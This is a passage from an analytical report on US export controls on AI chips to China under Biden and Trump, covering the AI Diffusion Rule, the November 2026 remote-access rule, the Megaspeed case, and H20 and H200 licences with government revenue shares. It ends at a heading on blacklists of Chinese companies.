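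Biden's AI Diffusion Rule made the foreign direct product rule for AI chips apply worldwide, whereas the 2023 version had covered only certain destinations. In a less noticed decision, BIS kept this worldwide reach when it rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, which calls the combination a major development. Trump's officials thus preserved one of the broadest claims of American jurisdiction, which came from a Biden rule they had disowned for eighteen months.

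The Trump administration introduced the guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips itself. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably involved American technology or tools, and that Huawei had probably made or obtained them without the required licences. American law forbids anyone to deal in goods knowing that an export violation has occurred, so a company that bought, financed or used an Ascend chip could be liable. BIS's first announcement said that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated American controls. Within days, after Chinese protests, BIS replaced this with a milder warning about the risks. The legal theory stayed the same, but guidance is easy to withdraw. BIS also has little means of finding Ascend users inside China, so the warning probably matters most to companies elsewhere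 that might otherwise buy from Huawei.

Trump's record on equipment is mixed. In May 2025, BIS sent letters restricting exports of chip-design software, but it lifted the restrictions about five weeks later. In August 2025, it revoked the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory makers, ship American tools to their Chinese plants without individual licences. Before the revocation took effect, BIS agreed to annual approvals for 2026. The plants kept running, but the two companies now need new US approval every year.

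The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had asked for looser HBM controls as part of a trade deal. HBM still had its own entry under code 3A090 in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's account of that month's rule. Trump was more willing to bargain with finished Nvidia chips, allowing China to buy first the H20 and then the more powerful H200.

### What the controls have achieved

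The controls' clearest effect is on the number and quality of chips that China can make. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper from December 2025, Chris McGuire compared Huawei's production plans with Nvidia's. He estimated that Huawei's total output of AI computing power was about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to about 2% by 2027. McGuire worked on the controls in Biden's White House, so he has an interest in showing that they work, but he relied partly on Huawei's published plans.

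Kessler's figure now looks too low as a guide to supply. According to data from the market researcher IDC that Reuters reported in 2026, Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI processor cards in China in 2025, and Chinese companies together had 41% of the market. The two numbers are not fully comparable, because IDC counts shipments and may include older and weaker products. The TSMC dies probably also explain part of the difference. If so, many of Huawei's sales resulted more from a failure to enforce the controls before 2025 than from the strength of Chinese factories.

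Equipment sales also show how incomplete the controls were. The House committee on competition with China reported in October 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of machinery from the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Much of it was for making older types of chip and was legal to sell. But many machines can make both older and advanced chips, and each new set of controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to order before the next.

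The effect on AI models is smaller. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese developers say they lack computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In a December 2025 paper, DeepSeek attributed gaps in its V3.2 model's knowledge to less training. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research.

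These statements suggest that the controls hurt, though they cannot show how large the gap would have been without them. Chinese developers have compensated by using more efficient methods, computers rented abroad and smuggled chips. A gap of months is also much smaller than the lead Sullivan had hoped for.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese substitution

The main objection to export controls is that they create a protected market for Chinese suppliers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the chip controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. By October he put it at zero, though IDC's figures imply that Nvidia still had about half the market over 2025 as a whole. Huang wants to sell more chips, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. A Chinese company that can buy an H100 has little reason to struggle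 with Huawei's software, and without customers Huawei would find it harder to improve.

Equipment provides evidence of this too. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the machinery for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. Earlier that month, Reuters had described a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that could generate the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for making one was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

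But Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's weaker chips even though Washington was willing to allow the sales. Looser controls would therefore have slowed China's switch to domestic chips less than Huang implies, because Beijing can protect its own chipmakers whatever Washington does.

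The objection is also weaker for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Controls on finished chips increase Chinese demand for Huawei's products, but controls on lithography and HBM limit how many Huawei can supply. The Ascend 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500, about five times that of the H20, so withholding the H20 did little to stop China from getting better chips in small numbers. Withholding EUV machines has done much more to keep those numbers small. On present evidence, the controls seem to have delayed Chinese chip manufacturing by several years, but also to have made the Chinese industry more determined.

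### The three tests applied

The core controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment have remained law under both Biden and Trump. The Bureau of Industry and Security still classifies AI chips by total processing performance and performance density, and the high-bandwidth memory controls and the foundry rule remain in the regulations. The ban on selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China has lasted since Trump's first term, but it depends on Dutch law, and the United States would find it harder to maintain if relations with the Netherlands broke down.

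The controls have broadened. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips now applies worldwide, and the foundry rule is harder to satisfy than it was when Biden left office. The Ascend guidance also suggests wider coverage, but it is too weak to matter much.

The two administrations have differed most in how they apply the controls to finished chips, because BIS adopted an easier licence review for the H200 in January 2026. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and therefore the same TPP of 15,832, more than three times the level at which Biden's officials refused licences by default. Trump's officials have so far applied the controls on equipment and memory much as Biden's did, apart from the brief restriction on design software and the yearly approvals for Korean plants.

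## Chips in third countries and remote access to them

A Chinese company that cannot legally import an advanced AI chip has two main ways to use one anyway. It can have one smuggled in through another country, which is a crime, or rent time on one in a data centre abroad, which was mostly legal until November 2026. Biden tried to close both routes with one worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule. Trump's officials refused to enforce it and, eighteen months later, brought back part of it in a narrower form.

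### Smuggling and renting

In a typical smuggling scheme, a company outside China orders servers from a distributor and signs a statement that it will use them in its own data centre. It then ships them to China or sells them to another firm that does. After a resale or two, the manufacturer has little chance of tracing them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The size of the trade is uncertain, but prosecutions confirm that it is large. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026, Trump's administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over smuggled semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

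Renting chips abroad requires no deception. The customer sends code and data over the internet, the chips process them where they are, and the results come back. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity in this way, and it repeated the view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This made sense under export law, which covers goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country, because a cloud customer receives none of them. But it let a Beijing company train a model in Malaysia on thousands of chips that it could not have brought to China. After 2023 the company needed a licence to own those chips abroad, but not to rent them from a Malaysian owner.

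### The AI Diffusion Rule

Biden's officials published their answer on 15 January 2025. Until then, exporters had needed licences to send AI chips only to certain countries. BIS extended the requirement to the whole world and then, as the research company Kharon describes, sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Close allies:** The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Britain, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
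- **Capped countries:** Most of the world, including India, Singapore, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, could buy chips up to a limit.
- **Embargoed countries:** China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes, along with Macau, could expect refusals.

BIS expressed the limits in total processing performance (TPP), on which an Nvidia H100 scores 15,832. Each capped country could import up to 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards this cap. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department publishes artificial intelligence diffusion rulemaking* (2025), an exception allowed one buyer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

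Large data-centre operators could escape the country cap by getting BIS's approval in advance. BIS split its existing approval scheme into a "universal" and a "national" version, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes. Companies from allied countries could get universal approval if they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in allied countries and no more than 7% in any one capped country. American companies also had to keep half of their computing power in the United States. National approval was for companies from capped countries and allowed each company about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. Both kinds came with security conditions. Biden's officials therefore wanted to keep the world's largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, as well as to stop diversion to China.

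The rule contained the first US export control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model without the money or chips needed to train it. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. It exempted models with published weights, since anyone could already download those.

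### Who objected, and the replies

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Microsoft argued in February 2025 that countries subject to the caps would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. The European Commission complained that BIS had split the European Union's single market, with Germany in the allied tier and Poland outside it. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* says that companies that had already started building data centres in Malaysia, Brazil or India now faced limits on the centres' size and use.

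Biden's officials replied that most orders were small enough to be exempt from the caps, and that a government could double its country's cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. This should have satisfied a university, but it did little for Poland or Switzerland, which faced a limit that their neighbours did not. Microsoft's warning about Chinese suppliers was weaker than it sounded, because Huawei could not make enough AI chips to meet Chinese demand in 2025, let alone to export.

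Not every American company opposed the tiers. In April 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them and to lower the limit for small orders, which it thought smugglers could exploit. Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's stories of smuggling as "tall tales", but prosecutions since then have made that reply look complacent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days after publication to comply with most of the rule, so the new administration had until 15 May 2025 to decide what to do with it. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It gave reasons close to those of the critics, including that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". BIS promised to formally rescind and replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as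 Biden Exits* (2025).

### Eighteen months without a replacement

Instead of setting caps, the administration negotiated with governments one at a time. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and in November 2025 Commerce approved exports to state-backed companies there and in the United Arab Emirates, with a limit of 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips for each company. Elsewhere, BIS relied on guidance in which it told chip sellers to look more closely at cloud companies when something seemed suspicious. The National Law Review noted that Biden had required cloud companies to do some of this checking themselves, and suggested that Commerce officials feared they had reopened the renting loophole.

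Non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule also accidentally cast doubt on an older rule, the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign branches. Holland & Knight explains that Biden's officials had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations when they wrote the Diffusion Rule. BIS had to settle the doubt in its guidance of May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), BIS was ignoring only the licence requirements that depended on a chip's destination, and only in deals that involved no company from China or another embargoed country.

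### Megaspeed and the dispute between Treasury and Commerce

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US officials suspect that it also sent chips to China. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips there over two years. Megaspeed denies breaking the law. The case shows why remote access and chip smuggling are hard to police separately. An operator with Chinese customers has a legitimate reason to buy large numbers of chips, and an inspector would have to count them to find out whether any had left.

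Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed while American agents and Singapore police checked the company's sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. This account comes from a joint statement that the Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce issued in November 2026 to correct what they called inaccurate information. The New York Times had reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, abruptly stopped the investigation after Nvidia intervened. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) draws on press coverage to give a less damning account. In this account, Nvidia's top lawyer told the investigators by email in August 2025 that Kessler had given permission. Kessler told his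 staff to handle the case "strictly by the book", and Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Most of this comes from unnamed officials. By 1 December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges.

Commerce also did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which caused an open quarrel in the cabinet. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a White House meeting two days after the midterm elections. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the list, and Lutnick replied that he would look into it. The article's unnamed sources say that Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against the company because he feared a worse trade war with China. On 13 November Bessent said publicly that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State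 Department and the US Trade Representative had all wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that "Commerce has the pen."

The two men also seem to have differed over leasing chips to Chinese companies. Rogelberg cites a New York Times report that Trump officials had approached Oracle about cancelling a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. Kessler said that Lutnick objected because cancelling the deal would halt a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Trump declined to take sides. He said he understood both positions and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

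The scandal grew quickly because Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that week over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. US officials reportedly suspected her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Within days, BIS released the rule on renting, which it credited to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS itself now decides the licence applications. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS may simply have been stating accurately who wrote the rule, or Commerce may have wanted to distance itself from a measure it disliked.

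### The rule of November 2026

The interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence for the chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre abroad that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS did not reclassify renting as an export.

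The requirement also applies after delivery. If a data centre operator in Jakarta buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a company from Shanghai, the operator needs a licence for the change, even if someone else imported the chips. Because BIS regulates exports and transfers abroad, the rule does not appear to stop Chinese companies from renting computers inside the United States. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access more generally.

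"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the combined score of all the chips that serve such customers:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

With Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000, the limit is about 333 chips. The Tencent deal would have exceeded it more than a hundred times over. But 758 H100s are still enough for serious work. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on chips with the same computing power as the H100. A cluster at the limit could do that in about five months:

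2,800,000 hours ÷ 758 chips ≈ 3,700 hours

The limit therefore makes it hard to train a 2026 frontier model on rented chips, but not a good 2024 model. Morrison Foerster explains that operators must count together any data centres they have linked to share work. A Chinese developer could apparently still rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators, though splitting a training run between them would be slow and difficult.

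BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on shopping sites and social media, because it did not think they posed the same threat. This exemption could be the rule's weakest point, because the chips that rank videos can also train language models, and BIS will often have to rely on the data centre for information about how they are being used.

Operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that do not get one may "face future export restrictions". BIS promised to review applications case by case, without presuming that it would refuse them. Much of the Chinese rental business in Southeast Asia now depends on how Kessler's office handles these applications.

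The second main part of the rule targets smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor cannot. Microsoft would still need a licence to rent large amounts of that capacity to a Chinese company.

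### What remains of the Diffusion Rule

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in the same document but kept two parts of it, as Morrison Foerster describes:

| Part of the Diffusion Rule | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licence requirement for AI chips worldwide | Rescinded; the requirement now covers the countries BIS had listed before 2025 and five more |
| Country tiers and caps | Rescinded |
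| Control of closed model weights | Rescinded |
| Several licence exceptions | Rescinded |
| Exception for chips in the course of manufacture | Kept |
| Worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips | Kept |

The manufacturing exception lets companies move AI chips between factories, packaging plants and warehouses without a licence for each shipment, so the industry had good reason to want it. The worldwide foreign direct product rule is more important, because it lets BIS regulate what a data centre in Jakarta does with chips made in Asia. Trump's officials would have found it much harder to write their own rule without this part of Biden's.

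The new rule also revives some of Biden's ideas, but not his wording. Data centre operators everywhere must again know who their customers are. Orders of any size from four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, whose chip imports Biden had capped, again need American permission unless the chips go to American companies. In this respect Trump's officials have been stricter than Biden's, who would have let a single buyer in Malaysia import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

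The Trump administration did abandon Biden's attempt to decide how much computing power each country should have. India, Poland and Switzerland no longer face a cap, and American cloud companies can build as much as they like in most of the world. This helps to explain why the administration could disown Biden's rule in public and reuse parts of it. In May 2025 it objected to the rule's treatment of friendly countries and its burden on American companies, and neither objection ruled out a rule against Chinese customers.

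The largest gap is that no standing export control covers model weights as of December 2026, even though both parties worry about the theft of American models. Commerce can still restrict a particular company's models by letter, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, but other developers get no instructions from such a letter on how to protect their own.

### Objections to the new rule

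Industry's main legal complaint is about several assertions BIS made on whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers had been lawful, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Operators had relied on BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014, and some now have to worry about contracts they signed in good faith. BIS partly addresses this with the 90-day period, which offers them a way to continue. The law firm also expects companies to question the 12,000,000 limit and how to add up linked sites, which they can do until comments close on 19 January 2027.

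There is also a reasonable case for not restricting chip rentals. A rented chip stays outside China, its owner can cut off the customer, and the revenue goes to Nvidia and its partners rather than to Huawei. Smuggled chips have none of these advantages, so it would be bad to push Chinese companies from renting to smuggling. But the owner has to be willing to cut off a customer, and the customer still keeps any model it has already trained and copied to China. BIS partly addresses the case against restrictions by allowing small rentals and keeping the option of licensing large ones.

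Partner countries also have a grievance, because Washington now treats them as smuggling risks. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. Singapore investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia, and asked the United States for help in September 2025. Its officials say they received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and lower status in its export control system.

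## Licences to sell AI chips to China

Biden's officials normally refused licences to sell Nvidia's most powerful chips to China. Trump's officials kept the licence requirement but began granting licences for the H200 in exchange for a share of the sales revenue. This is the clearest difference between the two presidents' decisions on China and AI. By December 2026, far fewer chips had reached Chinese data centres than the US had approved, mainly because the Chinese government did not want them.

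### Biden's presumption of denial

From October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed most applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. Few companies therefore had much reason to apply. When BIS dropped the presumption for some chips in 2026, it expected that change alone to add about 100 applications a year.

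Biden's officials limited the quality of the chips that China could buy legally, but not the quantity. Nvidia could sell China any number of H800s without a licence until October 2023, and then any number of H20s. In December 2023 Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around her limits, she would control it "the very next day", but she did not restrict the H20 during the rest of Biden's term. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in mid-2024 that Nvidia would sell China more than a million H20s that year.

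### The H20 and the 15% share

Trump's officials first tightened this policy. In April 2025 they told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip with similar memory or link speeds. The requirement covered fast memory, which the TPP formula leaves out. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders that it could no longer use. Three months later the administration told the company that it could resume sales, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

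In July 2025, Lutnick defended the reversal by saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also stressed that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

The licences came in August, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China if the government received 15% of the revenue. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, accepted the same terms for its MI308. According to McKay, in *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*, the deal could have raised more than $1 billion a quarter if sales had returned to their earlier level. But Chinese officials discouraged purchases, and Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter to October 2025, of which the government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

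### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025, five months after Lutnick's remark about the fourth-best chip, Trump said that China could buy the second-best, the H200. According to the law-firm site JD Supra, he allowed sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20.

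BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory that runs at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Using the makers' published speeds, the two presidents' policies compare as follows:

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No licence needed | Licence needed; sales allowed since August 2025 |
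| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Presumption of denial | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Presumption of denial | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to fit AMD's chip, whose TPP is less than 1% below it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, are well above both limits.

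To get a case-by-case review, the seller must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity needed for American buyers. Its shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the seller must give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

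Most of these conditions protect American customers or confirm that the chip is what the seller says it is. User screening and the ban on military use address the security risk itself, but once the chips are in China, American officials depend heavily on the buyer to comply.

The new policy also reverses the Biden-era pattern of making special chips for China, because it covers only chips already on sale in the United States. Under the volume limit, a chip with no American customers would have a China quota of zero.

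The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would therefore face an easier review for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia, although American officials could inspect the Malaysian one more easily. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China, and Trump used this detour to collect the government's 25%.

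### Whether the government may take a share

Critics have two main legal objections to the payments. ECRA forbids any fee for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application, and the Constitution bars any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State". Members of Congress cited both provisions in a letter (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025).

The 15% share was especially hard to defend. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not mention the payment, so the government could say it had not formally charged a fee. But the companies would not have offered the money without the licences. Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that a percentage of sales revenue is a fee under ECRA, whatever officials call it.

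When a charge on exports is challenged as unconstitutional, the government usually argues that it is a "user fee", a payment for a service. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected this defence for a harbour charge on exports, because the charge depended on the value of the cargo and not on the exporter's use of the port. A share of chip revenue has the same weakness. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that the payment was clearly not a user fee and that he could not see what to call it other than a tax.

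The H20 had a better defence. The think tank CSIS notes in *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* that many of the chips went to China directly from Taiwan, so Nvidia arguably did not export them from any American state.

Trump gave up that defence when he routed the H200 through the United States, but he gained another. The Congressional Research Service explains that the 25% is formally an import tariff, which the government collects when the chips arrive from Taiwan. Trump imposed it in January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court ruled against his emergency tariffs in February, but that ruling concerned a different statute.

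The new arrangement looks legally stronger because the government now charges for an import and can cite a statute. But Trump exempted chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that are about to leave the country, as an export tax would. It is also odd to treat these imports as a security threat when they are bound for China. If a chipmaker ever sued, a judge who considered how the tariff works in practice could well strike it down.

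### Licences issued and chips delivered

The best figures on licences come from Congress. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish records that BIS normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the release the most detailed disclosure in the statute's history.

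By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million that the sellers had requested in 21 applications, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The article also lists some of the approved buyers: Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), the search company Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). The Pentagon says that all four have ties to China's military.

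BIS had therefore approved about a quarter of the chips requested, which is far from both automatic approval and a presumption of denial. Nvidia says that the review took more than half a year and came with strict conditions. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

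Few of the approved chips arrived at first. Kessler told the House committee on 14 July that shipments were "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By then the obstacle was Beijing, which requires its own import approvals. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

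Sales picked up in the autumn. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. These figures are roughly consistent, since $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 chips at the price of about $27,000 that Reuters reported in December 2025, or about 9,000 for each of the ten companies that Washington had approved. The 25% tariff would have raised at most $600 million on these sales.

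In early November two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This figure is harder to reconcile with the other two. If Nvidia had already sold all of these chips, its $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 a chip. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or the estimate is too high. Hong Kong is at least a plausible place for a stockpile, because it is outside the mainland, as Beijing demanded, and BIS treats it as part of China, so the easier licence review applies.

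On 17 November Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. BIS had announced its rule on remote access a day earlier, and Nvidia created a board committee on national security and export controls on the day of Kress's statement, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But Nvidia said it had stopped despite holding approvals, so a new licence refusal does not explain the decision.

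The administration has not changed its policy on direct sales since the November rule. BIS still cites the January rule as the basis for its decisions, and Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". As of early December 2026, the licensing policy remained open, but Nvidia had no plans to ship.

### How far this breaks with Biden's policy

Chip licensing has changed in practice under Trump. BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips of a kind that Biden's officials had refused by default. Those chips still need a licence, though, and the H20 now needs one too. The law is also mostly the same. BIS rewrote the paragraph on how it reviews applications, but a case-by-case policy lets officials refuse every one. A future president could therefore return to something close to Biden's policy without publishing a new rule.

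The break looks smaller when measured by the computing power China received. A million H20s have about the same total TPP as 150,000 H200s, so Nvidia's customers in China may have gained more computing power from the weaker chips that Biden tolerated in 2024 than from the roughly 90,000 stronger ones that Nvidia sold them in the autumn of 2026. The 879,868 chips that Trump's officials had approved by May would have provided about six times the computing power of the million H20s.

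### The case for and against selling

The main argument for selling, made by Huang, is that access to Nvidia's chips keeps China dependent on the United States. He largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick of this, according to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026). The dependence is partly on software, because most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving their work to Huawei's chips takes time and money.

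Supporters also thought Huawei was catching up anyway. White House officials reportedly concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and that Huawei could make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If they were right, blocking H200 sales would make Nvidia lose customers without depriving China of much.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), answered these claims in a letter to Lutnick four days after Trump's announcement. He wrote that Huawei's system matches Nvidia's only by using more than five times as many chips, which China is short of. He added that the 910C relied on parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, so past sales did not show what Chinese factories could make. Moolenaar asked for a briefing by 15 January, and BIS put the rule into force that same day. The following week the House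 Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such sales, Roll Call (2026) reports.

The size of the approvals supports Moolenaar. Even if every approved chip was an H200, and every AI card that Huawei shipped in China in 2025 was as good as a 910C, the totals would be:

Approved American chips: 879,868 × 15,832 ≈ 13.9 billion TPP

Huawei's 2025 shipments: 812,000 × 12,500 ≈ 10.2 billion TPP

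In about six months, BIS approved more computing power than Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, supplied domestically in a year. The real gap is probably wider. The full 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell would have been equivalent to more than five years of Huawei's shipments at the 2025 rate.

Supporters of sales can reply that the United States has a large enough lead to allow them. Moolenaar himself put the US share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75%, and the H200 is a generation behind Blackwell. Supporters can add that Chinese companies denied legal chips will smuggle them or rent them abroad, though this argument has been weaker since BIS restricted large rentals in November 2026.

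The other argument for sales is that they pay for American research, but so far they have been too small to support it much. Nvidia's $2.4 billion from China is about 4% of the $57 billion the whole company earned in the same quarter a year earlier. Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. That would make a real difference to Nvidia's budget, but only if Beijing let Chinese companies spend the money on American chips.

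Beijing's limits on chip imports are the best evidence on whether sales would make China dependent on US technology, and they support both sides of the argument. Chinese officials appear to agree with Huang that large imports would hold back companies such as Huawei, since otherwise they would have less reason to limit them. But because they can limit imports, Washington cannot create the dependence that Huang promised. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that by the time BIS issued its rule, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and a supporter of the sales, had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200.

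The imports that Beijing allowed may have been the worst kind for the United States. A company with 10,000 H200s has about five times the computing power that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. That is enough for serious research but not to serve hundreds of millions of users, so Chinese companies still need Huawei's chips for everyday work. If Beijing keeps to this policy, small sales of the H200 will help China's best AI developers without taking much business from its chipmakers.

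## Blacklists of Chinese companies

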